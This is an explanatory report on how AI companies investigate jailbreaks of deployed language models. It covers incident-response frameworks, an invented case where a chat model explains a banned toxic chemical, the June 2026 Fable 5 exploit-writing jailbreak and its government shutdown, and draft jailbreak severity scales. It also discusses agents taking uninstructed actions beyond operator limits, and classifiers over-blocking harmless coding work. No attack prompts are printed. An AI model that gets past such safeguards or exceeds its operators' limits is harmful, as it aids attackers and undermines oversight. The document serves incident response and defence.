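# How AI companies investigate jailbreaks and other safety failures in deployed language models

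## What counts as a safety failure and how an investigation runs

A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text. It writes answers and computer code, and can write commands when connected to other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through chat apps and through programming interfaces that other firms use to build products. The models run on servers the company controls, so the company can usually record what people ask, cut off an account or replace a model. Developers try to stop models from doing some things, such as helping with weapons or malware. When this fails, someone has to work out what happened, how serious it was, whom it affected and what to change. Security teams have done this for ordinary software for decades, and the procedure for AI models is largely based on theirs.

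### The parts that can fail

Several parts of a chatbot work together to produce each answer. The main part is the trained model, a very large set of numbers (weights) adjusted during training. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, but refusal is a learned tendency that no rule in the software enforces. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the company or its customer places before the conversation. Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests or outputs and block or flag those that look harmful. Account controls, such as identity checks, usage limits and bans, determine who can use the model and how much. Many models can also use tools, such as a web browser or a customer's database, and a model that works through a task with tools is called an agent.

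A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse or misbehaviour, and a serious failure often involves the failure of more than one. If a dangerous answer reaches a user, the model failed to refuse the request and the classifier failed to block the answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the cause may be a combination of the user's wording, the model's behaviour, the documents it retrieved and the tools it ran.

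### Findings, incidents and logs

A jailbreak is a prompting method that bypasses a model's safeguards and elicits behaviour the developer meant to prevent. A jailbreak is called universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests and narrow if it works for only a few.

A reported jailbreak that works is a finding, meaning a weakness, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm. An incident is an event in which a safeguard failed, or harm occurred or was attempted, and that calls for a response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body, lists jailbreaks under "vulnerabilities & weaknesses" and treats incident reporting as a separate activity.

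Computer security makes the same split, but its definition of an incident doesn't fit jailbreaks well. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a legal definition that centres on the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information and systems. After a jailbreak, the service is still running and nobody has stolen data. The jailbreak usually counts as an incident under the definition's last clause, which covers violations of acceptable-use policies.

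Most investigations start from a report or from a flag, an automated mark on a conversation or account that may need attention. A reviewer, someone authorised to read flagged material and decide what it shows, works from the conversation log, which stores the prompts and outputs. A separate audit log records who looked at or changed something, and when, so the company can check its own investigators.

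### Four failures that look alike

Suppose a screenshot shows a company's model writing working malware. The user may have jailbroken the model. An investigator can test this by making the same request in plain words. If the model refuses the plain request but complies with the user's version, the user got past a safeguard.

If the model also complies when the request is made plainly, the jailbreak prompt didn't bypass a safeguard. People can misuse a model without a jailbreak when each request looks innocent, such as a scammer's request for a polite payment reminder, or when the developer never built a safeguard for that use. A single prompt is weak evidence in these cases, so the investigator has to look at the account's other requests and at other accounts that behave similarly. Banning the account may do more to stop this kind of misuse than improving a filter.

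The company may also have caused the failure itself, by releasing a new model version, editing the system prompt or misconfiguring a classifier. Investigators can usually recognize this because unrelated users start getting bad outputs from ordinary prompts on the same day, while the previous version behaves normally. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has separate categories for jailbreaking and for harmless prompts that trigger harmful output.

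A safety failure can also be an action that nobody told an agent to take. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the institute wrote with two US security agencies, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.) An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, an action therefore counts as instructed if it results from a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker planted in material the model reads. To establish that an action was uninstructed, an investigator has to check every text that entered the transcript, which is the record of the agent's run,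 including its actions and any written reasoning the company keeps.

Official categories do not match these four exactly. At a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories, attacks on an AI system and harm from its misuse or malfunction. A jailbreak used to get weapons advice arguably belongs in both. For such cases, McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, proposed at the same workshop that misuse count as a security incident if a hosted model was not supposed to serve the request.

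Investigators have some reason not to assume that a failure involved an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. The sample predates ChatGPT, though, and press reports probably miss a good deal of quiet misuse.

### Where the procedure comes from

NIST's guidance on handling computer-security incidents dates back to 1991, and the first edition of its standard guide, Special Publication 800-61, to 2004, according to Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The 2012 edition described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Revision 3, published in April 2025, dropped the cycle. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 incidents were relatively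 rare and teams usually finished with them in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before applying the lessons. They group their advice under six functions, with Govern, Identify and Protect covering preparation and Detect, Respond and Recover covering the response. They no longer explain how to perform each task, because the details change too often.

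*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the 2012 cycle to the most capable AI models. Its four stages are preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. It also lists what a developer can restrict after release: particular users, how often people may call the model, its capabilities or features, the permitted uses and, as a last resort, the availability of the whole model.

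The list gives a company options short of shutting a model down, which gets harder as customers come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on either. The proposal covers only models that stay behind the developer's interface. Most of these restrictions can't be enforced once anyone can download the weights.

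Official guidance for deployed models is still being developed. The October 2026 practices on control incidents mainly address training and evaluation. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, with a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and possibly a Part B on misuse and malfunction.

### The steps, and an invented case

Companies divide the work differently. The split below is typical and draws on the roles described by Nelson and colleagues and by CoSAI. Neither source includes a chemist or a biologist on the standard team, but O'Brien and colleagues call for outside domain experts, since a security engineer cannot tell whether a recipe would work.

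| Step | Evidence it needs | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Prompt, output, time, model version, session identifier | Threat analyst, who studies how people abuse the service |
| Triage (sorting by urgency) | The report and a first reading of the output | Threat analyst, with a domain scientist for technical content |
| Reproduction | Exact prompt, system prompt, settings, model version | Engineer; domain scientist judges the outputs |
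| Scoping (who else, since when) | Conversation logs, flags, account records | Threat analyst |
| Containment (stopping further harm) | Affected accounts and versions; copies of the logs | Engineer; a senior person approves drastic steps |
| Root cause | Change history, classifier results, controlled reruns | Engineer |
| Fix and retest | Original prompt, variants of it, harmless requests | Engineer and domain scientist |
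| Notification | Timeline, affected people, their locations | Lawyer, with communications staff |
| Record | All of the above, and the audit log | Incident lead |

In a hypothetical case, an outside researcher emails an AI company to report that a certain prompt makes its chat model explain how to produce a banned toxic chemical. The email includes the prompt, the model's answer and the time of the exchange. The threat analyst who opens it adds the model version and session identifier from the company's records.

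At triage, the analyst judges whether the report is real and how quickly to act. O'Brien and colleagues separate true positives from false alarms and from benign positives, such as a company's own approved tests. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling cases in the order they arrive. A staff chemist reads the answer and finds correct details that go beyond a textbook. The case gets the second-highest grade on the company's severity scale and is handled before the day's other reports.

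An engineer then runs the prompt 50 times on the same model version with the same settings. The model gives a detailed answer in 19 runs and refuses in the other 31. The chemist reads all 19 answers, because a fluent answer can still be wrong, and judges 12 of them to be dangerous.

Meanwhile, the analyst searches the conversation logs back to the model's release for similar prompts and finds 41 conversations from six accounts. Five accounts show only brief testing, but the sixth has 23 conversations, with follow-up questions about quantities and suppliers. The company now treats the finding as an incident. One business customer has zero data retention, meaning the company does not keep prompts and outputs after processing a request, so nobody can tell whether the jailbreak worked there too. Nelson and colleagues call the size of an incident one of the hardest things to establish, and warn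 that a superficial search can let it continue elsewhere unnoticed.

The team copies the relevant logs before it changes anything, as CoSAI recommends. The company then suspends the sixth account at once. It could have left the account open for a while to learn what its owner wants. Nelson and colleagues recognise that tactic in computer security but tell teams to consult lawyers first, because the delay can be dangerous. The company also sets its chemistry classifier to block more, and accepts that for a few days this will stop some students' legitimate questions. Brennen points out that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed, which is why stopgaps like this matter. She advises writing a short-term containment plan for every system before deployment.

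The prompt triggered the incident, but the root cause is the condition without which the failure would not have happened. Finding it requires a comparison. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) applies this logic to agents by comparing a rebuilt incident with a control that lacks only the suspected cause, to see whether the harm differs. The engineer in the invented case suspects the output classifier, whose training included few chemistry answers in this format. She retrains it on more of them, changes nothing else and runs the prompt another 50 times. One detailed answer gets through, down from nineteen.

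After a further round of training, 300 runs of the prompt produce no detailed answer, testers' variants also fail, and ordinary chemistry questions pass as often as before the incident. The company then deploys the new classifier and removes the stopgap. The lawyer determines whom the company must notify and by when, and whether to refer the sixth account to the police. The company also informs the researcher and warns other developers, whose models may share the weakness. The incident lead writes up the timeline, cause, actions and lessons. The audit log records which employees opened the 41 conversations. CoSAI suggests holding the review within one or two weeks of resolution and focusing on systems rather than blame.

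Real cases seldom keep to this order. With an agent still running, containment comes first and reproduction can wait.

### What carries over badly

Developers can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line of code, as a programmer can with an ordinary bug, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together. Instead, they retrain the model or put a filter around it, and either remedy can leave variants of the prompt working or block harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without directly removing the capability behind them. A company can usually show that a jailbreak works less often after a fix, but it can rarely show that the weakness is gone.

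Randomness makes this worse because models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can give different answers. CoSAI therefore concludes that investigators must preserve the raw outputs. Repeating the prompt helps up to a point. If a jailbreak works in a fraction $p$ of independent runs, the chance that $n$ runs all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a jailbreak that works 5% of the time, the chance that 20 runs all miss it is $0.95^{20}$, about 36%, and it takes 59 runs to reduce that chance below 5%. By the same arithmetic, the 300 clean runs in the invented case are still compatible with a success rate of about 1%, at which someone who tried a few hundred times would probably succeed.

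Even a successful rerun does not reveal why the model answered as it did. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. A company that cannot tell how far a problem extends may then suspend much more than it needs to. Security teams are also used to isolating an infected machine, but cutting off one machine may not stop an agent with access to many connected services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the May 2026 workshop.

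Much of the evidence in these investigations is what people typed to a chatbot, sometimes about their health or their marriage, whereas an ordinary computer break-in leaves mostly login records and network traffic. A search broad enough to find everyone who used a jailbreak will also show staff innocent conversations. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends keeping enough to reconstruct events without retaining needless sensitive content, and leaves standards for such evidence to future work. For now, companies largely write their own rules on who may read the logs, and outsiders cannot see the logs at all. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* therefore starts from public reports, and can test only whether the reported cause produces the harm and whether the harm stops when that cause is removed.

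## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its two newest models, the US government restricted them over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic took both offline, and Claude Fable 5, the one for general use, stayed offline for about two and a half weeks. Much of the investigation became public, though mostly through Anthropic and the officials in dispute with it.

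### Release and report

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use it. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Those safeguards were very important because, as *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts, Anthropic had repeatedly described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release.

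Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards, or attacking them to find weaknesses. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). AISI did find a narrower one. SC Media reports that the institute took a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. It extended the method to agents in about two days, but never got an agent to complete a long attack. AISI called these results interim and warned against using the times to measure how robust the safeguards were.

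Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found another way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly reported the findings to Anthropic.

The finding also reached the White House, but accounts differ on how. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call about another subject, and that officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describe a deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials that evening to share its report and at least five other companies also called. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown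 on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. It is therefore unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative.

### The order and the shutdown

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios. A person at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. In the talks that day, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could produce the same results.

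At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Export controls are rules on which foreign buyers may receive sensitive goods and technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

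Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that repeatedly checked whether Fable 5 still answered, and he logged losing access at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026).

The government and Anthropic then published very different accounts of the day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration called its source a "highly credible trusted partner", as quoted in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by CNAS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic complained that the government had provided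 only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

Both versions can be largely true. Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass directly, and by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. Anthropic therefore knew about the weakness, but apparently didn't know why officials considered it a national security threat. Amodei may well have declined to withdraw the model because he thought the weakness was minor.

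### Two weeks of review

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. In a second post, Willison (2026) relays an Axios report that they included the heads of its safeguards team and its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities. The report also said the staff were to meet the Commerce Department on 15 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. According to press accounts from that week, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

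The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. He cited an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Diversion means a controlled product reaching people who shouldn't have it. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

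In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. Anthropic also committed to giving government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notifying officials quickly of significant jailbreaks.

### What the tests compared

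During the review, Anthropic tested whether less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic reports that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. It names those three models, GPT-5.4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

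This comparison matters because a jailbreak adds risk only if it lets people do something they couldn't already do with other tools. If an attacker succeeds 30% of the time with a model that anyone can use and 30% of the time with a jailbroken Fable 5, the jailbreak hasn't helped them. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable 5, could write the same demonstration, which is good evidence that this particular output was not dangerous.

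It is weaker evidence about the technique. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. If several weaker models can find all of these flaws, the flaws are too easy to show what more Fable 5 can do. The technique might still have helped a good deal on harder code.

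In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed an experiment to test whether the jailbreak gives an attacker real help. It uses valuable real-world code that still contains a vulnerability which Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who doesn't know where the flaw is tries to exploit the code using Fable 5 and the reported technique, while others try with the two weaker models. If the person with Fable 5 does better, the jailbreak has helped. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

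### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier with the government's help, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company expects the few answers that get through to be too vague to help an attacker. Someone who kept trying could still get an answer eventually, but repeated attempts would be easier to notice. Anthropic had introduced 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, partly to investigate jailbreaks. The company gives no figure for how well the classifier handles variants of the technique.

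When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so the fix does little to stop someone from repeating Amazon's experiment. It is useful in harder cases, where Fable 5 might be able to do something that Opus 4.8 can't.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much more often, but even a small increase affects many people because nearly all coding requests are harmless. Suppose developers send a million coding requests in a day and 100 are malicious. A classifier that blocks 1% of the harmless requests stops about 10,000 of them, and one that blocks 2% stops about 20,000, even if it catches only a few more malicious requests.

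The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it was first released. Moussouris also objected that the fix was too restrictive. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defending computer systems. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so when the classifier sends their requests to a weaker model, they have no better model to use.

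### A bypass can be real and minor

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests. Its classifiers are meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could help either an attacker or a defender. They also block requests that are probably harmless but carry a small chance of harm. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

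Because of the margin, the classifiers may still block a dangerous request that someone has disguised to look a little safer. The margin also makes the safeguards block some harmless requests, so a jailbreak can get past a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor. It treats narrow jailbreaks that unblock something dangerous as more serious, and universal ones as the most serious. It considers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June to be minor.

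The idea is sensible, but it relies heavily on the judgement of whoever decides what belongs in the margin. Anthropic's example of an ambiguous request is asking a model to find security vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did for Amazon's researchers. By that example, the researchers got past the margin and into the ambiguous band. Anthropic acknowledges that minor jailbreaks sometimes reach that band, so its classification is consistent, but the line between minor and harmful jailbreaks is less clear than its diagram of separate bands suggests.

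### The disagreement over severity

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a safeguard, arguing that they had got the model to do ordinary defensive work. But she also reports that Fable 5 refused their first, direct request and later complied, which is the usual sign of a jailbreak. Her argument is more convincing as one about how serious the jailbreak was. Code that triggers a flaw can help an attacker break in, but it can also help a defender check a repair, and a model that never wrote such code would be worse at defence.

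Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests, because Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon report. The signatories were reassured because they doubted that the underlying model was exceptional, but Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as more effective at this work than any other model and relied on the safeguards.

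Some claims on the government's side went well beyond the known evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround, found by Amazon and five other companies, that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic and Moussouris have both read the Amazon report, and neither describes anything close to that.

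Officials had a better argument. Anthropic itself had warned about the abilities that the safeguards restricted, and a friendly company had got past those safeguards within days, so nobody could be sure what a hostile group would find with more time. This argument applied regardless of how dangerous Amazon's examples were. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A voluntary pause of a few days would probably have harmed Anthropic less than the order did. Anthropic replied that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so withdrawing a model whenever someone finds one would stop nearly all releases.

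### What remains unknown

Independent evidence could settle some of these questions, but little is public. Anthropic ran and reported the comparison tests, and it also chose Moussouris as a reader. We Got This Covered reports that a White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings. But confirmation that the bypass works would not establish that it gives attackers anything new.

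The Commerce Department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that they tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is a surprising view of the old safeguards if they were weak enough to justify the order. However, Anthropic is paraphrasing CAISI, and it doesn't describe the tests or say what CAISI had told the department before 12 June. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

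The jailbreak may also not have been the government's only reason for the order. The order covered Mythos 5 too, although Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners and using Mythos 5 didn't require jailbreaking Fable 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, as Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos. If these reports are right, the jailbreak triggered the order but may not have been its root cause.

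### Where the process broke down

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure the jailbreak's severity, so they argued about different things. Anthropic stressed how narrow the jailbreak was and how little it added to existing tools, while officials stressed the abilities of the model behind the safeguards. A shared scale would at least have made both sides address the same questions. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one afterwards. Anthropic also opened a programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

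They also had no shared evidence when the order came. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis at the time. Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. CNAS proposes a standing process in which CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on other developers' models and choose a response that matches the risk. A first joint comparison might have taken only a day or two, since Anthropic had already found by the evening of 12 June that other public models could discover the same flaws.

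Export controls were badly suited to the problem. They limit who may receive a technology, but the government objected to one kind of behaviour by one model. It had no obvious legal power to order a narrower fix, and its authority to use export controls in this case was also in doubt. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely through the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

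Anthropic had technical options that would have restricted less of the service. Fable 5 already passed sensitive requests to a weaker model when its classifiers detected them. The company could perhaps have sent all coding requests to that model while it trained the new classifier. This would have annoyed developers but kept the service running for everyone else. Officials might have rejected this, particularly if they were also worried about who had access to Mythos.

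The shutdown also hurt people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Gizmodo reports that Legion, a startup with employees in Canada, sued the government and told the court that each day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and sidelined its engineers. Glasswing partners lost a tool for repairing their own software. The order also hindered the investigation, since it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models and, as thezvi notes, shut out the UK's AISI, which had found its own jailbreak before the launch.

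## Grading how serious a jailbreak is

In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 came back online, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the scale with its Glasswing partners to give developers and governments common terms for the next dispute. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, published a Jailbreak Rating Framework with nearly the same four measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. As of early December, both scales are still drafts, and there is no agreed standard.

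### The four axes

Two of the CJS axes, capability gain and breadth, describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker. Two others, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe how soon the jailbreak could become a real problem.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
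| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works with one prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization are easy to confuse because both involve skill. For capability gain, the assessor judges whether the output would speed up an expert hacker or help only a beginner. For ease of weaponization, the assessor assumes the attacker already knows the technique and judges how much skill with language models it takes to use. A jailbreak that takes days of prompting but gives a professional hacker something new would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

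How much an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what is already available. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals can already buy these attacks on the black market, so a jailbroken model that launches an ordinary one gives them nothing new. The jailbreak would score only if the model's attack were better than the ones on sale.

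Anthropic also lowers a jailbreak's score when the model's output is too unreliable to replace an expert. For example, if a jailbroken model lists 100 suspected flaws in a program and only five are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the five.

### From four scores to one level

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the finding CJS-0, "informational", however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

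In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives examples of the most and least serious ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, the most serious, while a simple database attack that common tutorials already explain gets CJS-0.

Experts may raise the computed level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in very widely used software. They might also raise it because the developer has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak is much worse when combined with another unfixed weakness.

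Allowing the total to be raised but not lowered makes sense, since a company will more often be tempted to play down a jailbreak than to exaggerate it. But the rule covers only the total, so a company that wants a low rating can still score the individual axes low.

Anthropic plans to use the level to decide how quickly to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it has promised to begin deploying stopgaps as soon as it confirms the severity.

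### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, as an example of the changing baseline. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* dates the flaw's discovery to November 2021 and the patch to December, and estimates that about a tenth of all digital assets, such as servers and web applications, were vulnerable.

Anthropic's example compares a jailbroken model that finds the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 with one that finds the same flaw today. In December 2021, no other tool could find it, so the jailbreak would give an attacker a capability nobody else had and would be severe. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that finds it adds no capability and gets CJS-0.

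Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a new assessment can produce a lower level. This doesn't conflict with the rule against lowering a level, which presumably applies within a single assessment.

The 2021 case also shows why experts need to be able to raise a severity level. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total score even though Log4Shell is one of the most dangerous software flaws ever found.

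An assessor learns less about the technique from the present-day case, because Log4Shell was probably in a current model's training data and the model may be recalling the flaw rather than discovering it. A score of zero is fair for that output, but the same jailbreak might still be valuable on code that nobody has examined before.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 raises the same difficulty. Any CJS score based on the public evidence is an unofficial interpretation, but the CJS axes help show what the two sides disagreed about.

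The outputs in Amazon's report appear to provide no capability gain, since weaker public models could reproduce them. The scoring would therefore stop at CJS-0, which fits Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor.

If the capability gain were above zero, the other axes would count. Breadth would probably be low but not zero, since the technique worked on several vulnerabilities but apparently for only one kind of work. Ease of weaponization is harder to judge. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris describing a "multistep and manual process" for turning the model's output into test scripts. That suggests a fairly low score, although the prompting itself seems to have required little skill.

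The discoverability of Amazon's technique changed within days. It was confidential at first, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero. But the researchers had found it within days of the model's release, so others could probably have found it too. By 16 June Moussouris had described it publicly, which would justify the full score.

The rating therefore depends mostly on whether the capability gain is zero. Officials were worried about what the technique could do on harder code, and nobody has published a test of that. Suppose an assessor gives the finding one point for this possibility, and the other three axes add up to five. The total is six, but if the capability gain were scored as zero, the stop rule would exclude the other five points. So the rating is most sensitive to the score with the weakest evidence. A fair rating in mid-June would have been CJS-0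 for what Amazon had demonstrated, with the technique's score left open until someone had tried it on harder code.

A jailbreak can also get a low score when the safeguards didn't work as intended. Along with the scale, Anthropic published a list of the cyber tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find under "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers block partly as a safety margin. Writing exploits is under "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers are supposed to block, and there is no exception for exploits that weaker models can write. Amazon's exploit demonstration arguably belongs in the high-risk group, but it scores zero for capability gain.

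### The judgements behind a score

Grading a jailbreak requires deciding which tools belong in the baseline. A restricted model like Mythos 5 presumably doesn't, because most attackers can't access it. It is less clear whether to include a public model that has the ability but whose safeguards block the request, since an attacker would have to jailbreak that model first.

Finding a universal jailbreak can be quite cheap. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, tried 1,500 combinations of publicly documented jailbreak techniques on each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found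 none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

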